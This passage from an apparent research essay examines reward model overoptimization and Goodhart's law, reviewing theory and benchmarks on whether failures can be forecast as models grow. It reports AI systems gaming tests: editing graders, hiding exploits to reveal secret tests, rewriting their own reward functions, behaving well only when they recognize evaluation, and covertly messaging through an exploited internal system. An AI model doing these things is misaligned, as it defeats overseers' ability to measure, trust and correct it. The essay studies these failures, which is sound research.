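The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports trying several forms and keeping one that extrapolated well, so the formula's success is partly a result of how it was chosen. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) would have removed an infinite slope at the origin, which the paper concedes is unrealistic, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. The paper also reports no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. Fits to these scores at low divergence systematically underestimated them at higher divergence, even though they too followed a smooth curve.

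Best-of-n sampling can't extend the test much further. Reaching 100 nats requires ln n to be about 101, or roughly $7\times10^{43}$ samples for each question. But a difference of 100 nats is not unusual for a trained policy, since a difference of 0.2 nats per token from its starting model adds up to 100 nats over a 500-token answer.

### Two curves that agree up to 10 nats

An invented example shows how little data below 10 nats may reveal about 100. Suppose the gold score follows one of these two curves:

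$$R_A=d\,(1-0.15\,d),\qquad R_B=1.95\left(1-e^{-d/1.65}\right).$$

Curve A has the best-of-n form and peaks at about 11 nats. Curve B levels off and never falls.

| Nats | d | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.86 |
| 50 | 7.1 | −0.43 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 10 | −5.00 | 1.95 |

Up to 10 nats, the two curves differ by at most 0.05 standard deviations, which is the standard error of an average over 400 independent outputs. At 100 nats, one curve predicts a policy far worse than the starting model, while the other predicts a policy slightly better than the policy at 10 nats. Testing the two curves at 25 nats with best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples per question.

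Theory doesn't narrow the range much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) consider gold scores that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy K nats away from the starting one can't raise the average score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same proof limits how far the average can fall. At 100 nats, the average could be anywhere within about 14 standard deviations of where it started, and both curves are well inside that range. Curve A would cross the limit at about 259 nats, so it can't hold beyond that point, but it could still be right at 100.

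A more precise experiment could tell A from B, but it would still miss a flaw in outputs that nobody has sampled. Suppose one in 500 million ordinary outputs has a higher proxy score than all the others and a gold score of −5. Best-of-60,000 selects such an output about 0.01% of the time, which lowers the average gold score by less than 0.001. With 500 million samples, or 19 nats, it selects one 63% of the time, and the average falls to roughly −2.5.

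Real flaws can be much more ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy trained against it apologized more and more until the training run collapsed.

### Heavy and light tails

The outcome in the limit depends on the proxy's largest errors and how they relate to true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

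If the true value V and the error X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a response with a proxy score of 20 most likely has a V and an X of about 10 each, so it really is very good. If the error instead has a heavy tail and exceeds x with probability $x^{-3}$, an error of 20 or more occurs once in 8,000 responses, while a true value above 10 still occurs only about once in $10^{23}$. Almost every response that scores 20 is then an ordinary one with a huge error.

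Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the error is independent of true value and has a tail thinner than any exponential, selecting for ever higher proxy scores raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the same selection eventually leaves average true value where it started.

A KL penalty is supposed to prevent this by discouraging a policy from moving away from the starting model. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can fail because a policy can earn rare, enormous rewards with almost no divergence. In the example, the starting model produces an error above a million with probability $10^{-18}$. A policy that produces such errors once in 100,000 responses raises its average proxy score by at least 10 but diverges by only about 0.0003 nats. True value hardly changes, since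 the other 99,999 responses are what they would have been. If the error had an exponential tail, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats. The theorem establishes that such policies exist and score well, but it doesn't show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think training that trades reward against divergence would more likely let both grow.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between goal and measure among the options that score highest on the measure. When the goal is bounded and the error has an exponential tail, this correlation drops to zero beyond some point, and further optimization neither raises nor lowers true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong version, the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so the correlation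 becomes negative and further optimization lowers true value.

They derive a rough rule for power-law errors. If the measure and the goal have correlation ρ over all options, selecting a top fraction smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%. Selecting safely from the top 1%, which takes 4.6 nats, would require a correlation of 0.99995. Extending the rule to 10 nats would require a correlation within about one part in a billion of 1.

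### Errors that depend on true value

If a proxy's errors are independent of true value, better responses are always at least as likely as worse ones to exceed any given proxy score, so selecting for high scores can't push average true value below that of the unoptimized model. Heavy-tailed errors alone can therefore, at worst, eliminate the gains from optimization. The best-of-n formula, however, predicts that true value falls below its starting point of zero once divergence exceeds four times its level at the peak. For that to happen, the errors must be related to true value, with the highest scores going to outputs that are worse than average.

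Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains over-optimization in the OpenAI experiment. Policies that find large errors may do so through features that are bad in themselves. The researchers also allow for other explanations, such as OpenAI's reward models having heavier tails than the ones they examined.

Dependence can also spoil the result for light tails. In one of their examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses with a true value below −1 or above 1, and between those values it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The noise averages zero at every level of true value, and nothing has a heavy tail. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle, so true value can't rise far. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It works out at 1, because the noisy responses nearest to 1 need the least luck, but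 true value stops improving in either case.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which optimizing the measure drives the expected goal toward minus infinity. The error again averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is most negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption more generally and likewise finds that the effect of optimization depends on how the error relates to the goal as well as on how thick the error's tail is.

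An experiment would therefore have to establish how large the errors get at the extremes and what sort of outputs they favour. The second is harder because it requires knowing the true values of outputs that the experimenters may never have seen.

### What 16,000 samples reveal about a tail

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and with Starling they also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but the authors think text from a chat model is the more relevant test.

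Because sampling is an inefficient way to probe the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores as highly as possible. The best sequence they found was no use to an optimizer, since a policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The evidence favours light-tailed scores. A proxy with heavy-tailed errors would usually have heavy-tailed scores, so this suggests that the errors are light-tailed too.

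But a sample of 16,000 extends no further into the tail than best-of-16,000 sampling, which is 8.7 nats. If a reward model's errors were normal for all but one response in a million, and followed a power law for that one, there would be a 98% chance that 16,000 samples contained none of the exceptions and looked exactly like samples from a normal distribution. Yet the exceptions would determine what happens under strong optimization. The search reaches further into the tail than sampling does, but only through the sequences its algorithm selects. The paper notes that there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences and that a better search might find heavy tails after all.

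Standard evaluations usually compare average proxy and gold scores on new prompts. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), this misses disagreements between the two among the highest rewards, where they affect optimization most.

If one could assume a shape for the tail, forecasting would be much easier. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers. They assume that the proxy's scores for right answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and that those for wrong answers are normal with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. With few samples, the group with the higher mean tends to supply the winner. With many, the group with the wider spread does. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong ones the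 wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose right answers score one unit higher on average than wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the crossing comes at about 270,000 samples, or 11.5 nats. If it is 1.1, the crossing comes at about $5\times10^{21}$ samples, or 49 nats, and if it is exactly 1, there is no crossing. The formula is a first approximation, and accuracy can begin to fall before the crossing. Still, a few thousand labelled answers would be enough to distinguish the three cases and forecast a reversal that no one has observed. The forecast depends on scores at 49 nats following the same normal curves as scores near the average, which those few thousand answers can't confirm.

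*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a proxy's errors among the highest-quality responses affect the optimized policy far more than its other errors. A proxy with such errors may look acceptable at low divergence and then do badly as divergence grows, while one that ranks only the top 10% correctly does nearly as well as a perfect proxy at moderate divergence. But in the paper's model, an optimizer whose proxy exactly reverses the order of the top tenth still ends up at the 90th percentile of ordinary responses, which loses some value but isn't disastrous. Value collapses only if the proxy puts bad outputs at the top, as in the example of the output that turns up once in 500 million.

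### Other algorithms and newer models

Over-optimization also occurs in models other than OpenAI's and in training without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO). They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

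Win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased. Many of the runs with the loosest limits performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The exception was the largest model trained with a method called IPO, which showed little or no over-optimization.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. But the best-of-n formula, a parabola in d, fitted about equally well. The data therefore don't show whether a policy loses all its gains at 4 times the peak's KL divergence, as the best-of-n formula implies, or at 7.4 times, as the reinforcement learning formula implies. Neither formula can hold indefinitely for win rates, because both fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

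Studies with newer models have mostly built on the original design without testing stronger optimization. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt, which is about 8 nats. Their main finding is about how the peak score depends on the amount of preference data, and is not a test of the formulas in d. *APLOT* (2025) proposes a new way to train reward models and uses proxies with 8 billion parameters and a gold model with 27 billion. With this method, the gold score rises steadily over the whole range tested, which is encouraging, but it could still peak just beyond that range.

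### Human judges

All these experiments use a model as the final judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that nearly all earlier work is synthetic because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. To make its own test more realistic, the paper drops the gold model and compares successive versions of the trained model with each other. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work.

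The older results with people cover a shorter range. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* optimized summaries with best-of-n up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats, against reward models trained on human comparisons. It also optimized them against ROUGE, which automatically measures a summary's word overlap with a reference summary. Over-optimization appeared to set in much sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models. This supports the general finding that better proxies tolerate more optimization, but there is far too little data to fit a curve for human judgment.

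Direct evidence also shows that a simulated judge can be misleading. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained language models on simulated human preferences and then had people evaluate them. The best model trained with PPO on the standard simulated preferences won 43% of human comparisons, slightly less than the starting model's 44%. PPO reached 55% with real human preferences and 50% with a simpler simulation that used a single GPT-4 judge. The simulator still ranked training methods in the same order as human data did. Synthetic experiments may therefore be fairly reliable for comparing how well methods resist over-optimization, but not for estimating how much true value each method delivers.

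Gao and colleagues regard this gap as the main limitation of their work. Their gold score measures the difference between the proxy and the labels, but not the difference between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. The people who rated it approved because they thought it had grasped the ball, and an experiment with a gold model can't detect that kind of error.

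Their other reservation is about adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy. They thought the models in their experiments weren't capable enough to do this, but that later systems might be. They wrote that their formulas may break down if that happens, and advised caution in using them for extrapolation. Running more samples through the same models wouldn't test this, because it increases the optimization without making the models any more able to manipulate the proxy.

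## Whether behaviour changes in kind as models grow more capable

Stronger systems may do something different from weaker ones, not just more of the same, so a curve fitted to weaker systems may not extend to them. A model that can write a program but can't find the script that grades it can raise its score only by changing the program. If it can also find and edit the script, it can raise its score without changing the program. Editing the script is a case of adversarial Goodhart, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does not test.

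Behaviour can change suddenly even if every skill behind it improves smoothly. A hypothetical agent, for example, can earn its score in two ways. Honest work earns 0.6 points on average, all of it real value. Tampering with the grader earns 1 point and produces nothing of value, but it takes 20 steps, and a single mistake leaves the agent with no points. If the agent gets each step right 97% of the time, tampering succeeds 54% of the time, so honest work scores higher on average. At 98% per step, tampering succeeds 67% of the time and scores higher. An agent that picks the higher-scoring option switches somewhere between the two, and the true value of its work falls from 0.6 to 0. A plot of true value alone would stay flat until the drop, but someone who also measured the agent's reliability on the separate steps could have predicted it.

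### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps may be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that all-or-nothing metrics produce sharp jumps where smoother ones show steady progress. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so scores can jump even though the probability of getting each token right has risen gradually. Similarly, as reliability per step rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the success rate on the 20-step exploit rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%.

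Smooth metrics can mislead as well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of two models that ignore the question in a multiple-choice test with four options. A model that always puts 100% on the same option has an average Brier score (the sum of its squared errors) of 1.5. A model that puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, half the error, even though it is no better at answering the questions. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), changing the metric also doesn't remove the jumps in performance on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and translation.

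If a jump in measured performance comes from the scoring, a finer measure makes it easier to forecast. The jump is no less serious, because an exploit with 19 of its 20 steps correct may do no damage, while one with all 20 correct may do a lot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a capability can emerge suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually, so testing a half-trained model's behaviour gives limited assurance about the finished one.

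The switch from honest work to tampering is a real threshold, and no change of metric removes it. The agent has adopted another strategy.

### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found switches of this kind in small reinforcement learning agents. The agents worked in four simulated environments, where they controlled cars on a highway, set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the right concept in the wrong way, and one monitored only part of the road. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

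The experiments varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their neural networks across two to four orders of magnitude. As a check, they also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, sharply with four of them. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway drove faster and raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp never arrived. Commute time is a continuous quantity, so the choice of metric doesn't explain this drop.

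The other results were milder. Larger networks lowered the diabetic patient's risk but raised the cost of treatment, without any sudden change. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks mostly earned more true reward as well, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. With another Riverraid proxy, larger networks did not lower the true reward but longer training did, so the result can depend on which kind of capability experimenters increase.

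Pan and colleagues concluded that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough to ensure the safety of ML systems". Their examples establish this but provide little evidence about how common thresholds are, because the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed and had few networks for each one. For five of the cases, they later released collections of 10 to 23 policies each, and with so few points it is hard to tell a steep slope from a jump.

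The researchers also tested whether software could detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small trusted policy. One detector rated a bad policy more suspicious than a good one 89% of the time in a traffic simulation, but only 45% of the time in the COVID simulation, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

### Two policy sizes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment at OpenAI produced a more reassuring result. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although one might expect the larger policy to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. Switching to a much larger proxy gave similar results.

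*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that there may be trends that two policy sizes can't reveal. The sizes differ by a factor of five, while Pan and colleagues varied theirs by a factor of at least a hundred. If a threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere within four orders of magnitude, on a logarithmic scale, a factor of five would have a 17% chance of containing it. The setup also gave the larger policy little use for extra abilities, because both policies could only write answers for a reward model to score, with no files to edit and no grader to attack.

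### Do stronger models cheat more?

Language models that work with tools have more options, and since 2025 several groups have measured how often the models use these options to cheat, with conflicting results.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for standard coding problems so that they contradicted the written specification. The models were told to follow the specification, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of one set of tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. On another set of tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

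*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Agents built 30 programs, the largest of which was an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests. The paper measures reward hacking by the gap between visible and hidden scores, which was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared.

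Low skill affects the two measures in opposite ways, which may explain part of the conflict. A weak model that tries to cheat on an impossible task and fails counts as honest in ImpossibleBench, while one that works honestly but can't make its features fit together counts as hacking in SpecBench.

Counting attempts avoids both problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in its cybersecurity tests, using a language model to review everything the tested models did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate showed no clear relation to capability. AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also suggests this. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%, while the more successful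 Claude Opus 4.5 never did. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the DeepSeek comparison suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale from rates like these.

Training experiments allow a more controlled comparison. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers gave models a fake reward for using the word "absolutely". Models that reason before answering exploited it sooner than models that don't, but both ended up using the word in nearly every response. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked less, though a model with 32 billion parameters still hacked 11.9% of the time with the better of two reward designs.

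The evidence that cheating has become more sophisticated is stronger than the evidence that it has become more frequent. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) traces a progression from a simulated boat that circled endlessly to collect bonuses to the cyberattacks that OpenAI models carried out in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test. Rogero works for MIRI, which has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, but he also calls the results on frequency mixed. Part of the progression reflects opportunity, since the boat had no network to attack. But an older model given the same network probably couldn't have done much with it. More skilled models can also do more harm even if they cheat at the same rate.

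### Longer tasks and messier errors

Longer tasks seem to make the problem worse. In SpecBench, the gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation, though.

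Task difficulty has a less consistent effect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested cheated more as tasks became harder. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models cheated less on a harder coding benchmark, apparently because cheating on it was harder too. The invented agent with the 20-step exploit shows why both can happen. Whether a model cheats depends on how much reward honest work earns compared with cheating, and a harder task can lower either.

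In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether the errors of capable models look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They have a model attempt the same task many times and split its error into bias and variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high bias, and one whose wrong answers are scattered has high variance. They measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

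The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, so the extra time that harder questions take doesn't fully explain it. The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer step by step. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably.

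Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the relentless optimizer in the argument for value fragility is less likely to appear. But they believe the objectives in their tasks were essentially correct, whereas value fragility is about errors in the objective itself. They worry that if an objective were badly specified, bias from the specification would come to dominate as models improved, because the other sources of error would shrink and it wouldn't.

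Scattered errors are also easier to remove. If variance makes up 90% of a model's error, averaging 32 independent answers cuts the variance to a thirty-second and leaves the bias untouched. Bias then accounts for 78% of the error that remains. (Averaging doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, as the paper points out.)

### 11 hours or 270

Cheating can also make a model's capability hard to measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits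 in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. Discarding the affected runs gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the long tasks and an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. From other benchmarks and the general trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI reviewed and approved the post before METR published it, and METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

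Plotting cheating against capability requires a capability score, but the score here varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR's standard method may also understate the ability that matters most for adversarial Goodhart, because it counts finding a task's secret tests as a failure even though doing so takes skill.

### Models that recognize tests

Sol also reasoned about the environment METR was evaluating it in. Models increasingly recognize tests, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

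How models' recognition of evaluations changes with scale is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it follows a power law in model size across four model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared more sizes within each family and found that recognition sometimes rose and fell as models got larger, or declined, so one simple law doesn't fit.

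A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently, but in the worst case it behaves perfectly in every test it recognizes. If such a model fails at rate e in ordinary use and recognizes a fraction r of tests, its failure rate in testing is (1 − r)e. If it passes all N tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that e is below about 3/(N(1 − r)). With 90% recognition, passing a million tests is as informative as passing 100,000 that the model doesn't recognize. With 99.99% recognition, it is as informative as passing 100, and the model could still fail 3% of the time in ordinary use. If the model recognizes every test, we learn nothing about e from the results.

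This could also create a false trend. If three successive models each fail 10% of the time in ordinary use but recognize none, half and nine-tenths of their tests, testers will record failure rates of 10%, 5% and 1%. (The error can also go the other way. A model that takes a task for a game may exploit a loophole that it would leave alone in real work.)

### Can anyone see the next failure coming?

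These results support two readings. One is that greater capability keeps bringing new kinds of failure, so people can't rely on past trends. The other is that failures appear gradually and visibly, so people can watch the trends and respond. A series of smaller surprises would be enough for the first reading to hold, even without a single decisive transition.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment that both sides can cite. Researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions, a new kind of failure that nobody had trained them to produce, and further training didn't eliminate it. But it appeared in fewer than 1% of trials, so researchers could study it while it was rare. The review adds that such a training sequence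 may not arise naturally.

The best evidence for the second reading is that models often try to cheat before they can do it well. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that staff first looked for cheating in unusually high-scoring runs of OpenAI's o3. When they read every run in the affected groups of tasks, they found far more cases, because many attempts had failed. Failed attempts are useful early warnings that people will miss if they look only at scores.

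METR is also somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It adds that it might become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to evade detection rather than to behave better.

A failure can develop gradually and unnoticed, as one did in the months before the July 2026 cyberattacks. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first using it to pass messages and later gaining administrative control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company fixed the flaws and continued training, and within days the models found a new way to communicate through the system.

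Better data could separate the two readings. Developers would need to take a series of models, closely spaced in capability and trained in the same way, and test them all on the same tasks with the same opportunities to cheat. They would record attempts and partial successes as well as completed exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* also asks for the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Before each new model was tested, forecasters would write down which failures they expected and how often they expected each one.

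Suppose a model never attempts a certain kind of sabotage in 3,000 test runs, so its rate of attempts is at most about 0.1%. If the next model, only slightly more capable, attempts it in 20% of runs, that behaviour has changed in kind. If the earlier model had instead attempted it in 2% of runs and usually failed, the change would be one of degree, and counting failed attempts would have revealed the behaviour early. Both results would need checking against records of ordinary use, because a model that recognized the tests could produce either pattern.

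## Whether the evaluator can improve as fast as the optimizer

When developers notice a new kind of failure, they can collect labels on it and train a new reward model. Most of the theorems and curves so far leave this out, because they hold the proxy fixed while the optimizer gets stronger.

Doubts like Grace's depend heavily on whether the evaluator can keep up with the optimizer. A critic of value fragility can concede that if developers froze a learned measure of value and then made the system pursuing it far more capable, the result would probably be bad, but argue that developers don't have to freeze it. Image classifiers improved as researchers gave them more and richer data, and a measure of value might improve in the same way. A defender of value fragility can reply that a model may get very good at prediction without learning a measure of value that matches ours, and that we have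 no reliable way to check whether it matches.

If the proxy can change, fragility in practice depends on how fast the evaluator improves relative to the optimizer, and researchers can measure that on present models. Suppose training moves one generation of models 5 nats from its starting policy, while the reward model tolerates 20 nats before the gold score peaks. Each later generation doubles the first figure and raises the second by half. The ratio between them starts at 4 and falls to 3, 2.25, 1.7, 1.3 and then 0.95. Five generations in a row show no over-optimization and the sixth does, but anyone who had plotted the ratio would have seen the trend by the third. (The comparison works only within one training method.)

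### Retraining in rounds

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a short calculation of what retraining might gain. With a single proxy, reinforcement learning over a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, yields a gold score of d(a − b ln d). Now divide the distance into k equal rounds. Before each one, developers collect fresh labels on the current policy's outputs and train a new reward model. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, it yields (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and k rounds together yield

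$$R_k(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k).$$

Retraining therefore adds b d ln k to the final score.

The calculation assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their observation that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grows steadily.

For example, suppose a is 1, b is 0.4 and the total distance is 10, which is 100 nats. A policy trained against one proxy throughout peaks at a gold score of 1.8 standard deviations after 20 nats, then falls to 0.8 by the end. With four rounds the final score is 6.3, and with ten it is 10. With k rounds, the peak comes at k times the original d, or k² times as many nats, so three rounds would move it from 20 nats to about 180.

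The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. At 30 rounds it gives 14.4, just above the limit of about 14.1 for normally distributed gold scores at 100 nats. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once rounds became short enough, but left the question of when to future work.

The assumption that *a* stays constant matters more for value fragility. It requires judges to compare the latest policy's outputs as accurately as they compared the first policy's. If *a* fell by 0.2 after each round in the example, four rounds would give a score of 3.3 instead of 6.3, and a fifth round of the same length would lower the score.

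### Four rounds in practice

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports a direct test with small models. It used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that supplied new labels in each of four rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats of divergence. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds worked best, but each round's reward model then took more compute to train than the last. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

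In those runs, the researchers returned the policy to its starting point before every round, so only the labels carried over. The formula instead describes a policy that continues from where the last round left it. When the researchers tried this, the policy over-optimized early and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Its outputs had also become much less varied, so later training had few different outputs to learn from.

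The formula's gains come from stopping sooner, but each round lasted 6,000 steps and went past the peak, so this isn't a fair test of the formula. The result does show that a better evaluator may not repair a policy that an earlier evaluator has damaged, so when developers retrain matters as well as how often.

### Errors that survive retraining

The added term b d ln k offsets only the decline that b describes, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart. It does not correct errors that reduce the value of a, including regressional Goodhart.

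Retraining also does not correct any difference between the labels and what people want. If judges overrate confident answers, they will do so in every round. A reward model that fits their labels more closely will then push the policy toward such answers more efficiently. The gap between proxy and gold scores will shrink, and the experiment will look like a success.

Retraining could make adversarial Goodhart worse. A policy that can influence its judges would affect the labels used to train its next reward model, and the formula's constant coefficients would no longer mean much.

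### The price of another nat

Fresh labels cost money, so the evaluator's growth depends on how much optimization each additional comparison supports. Aouad and colleagues studied this in September 2026. They prove that a policy trained on M comparisons, and K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards, can raise average true value by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

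Here σ is the standard deviation of true value across responses, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt.

The K term limits any policy that far from its starting point. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The proof assumes that the true value of each response is an independent draw from one normal distribution, so the labels give no information about responses outside the data, whose expected value is the mean. The policy therefore can't do better than choose the best response in the data that suits the prompt. The best of m normal draws is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean.

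If p is 1, then 300,000 comparisons support 13.3 nats, and further divergence can't raise the limit on the gain. Doubling the 13.3 nats to 26.6 takes about 180 billion comparisons and raises that limit by only 41%. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support 6.4 nats.

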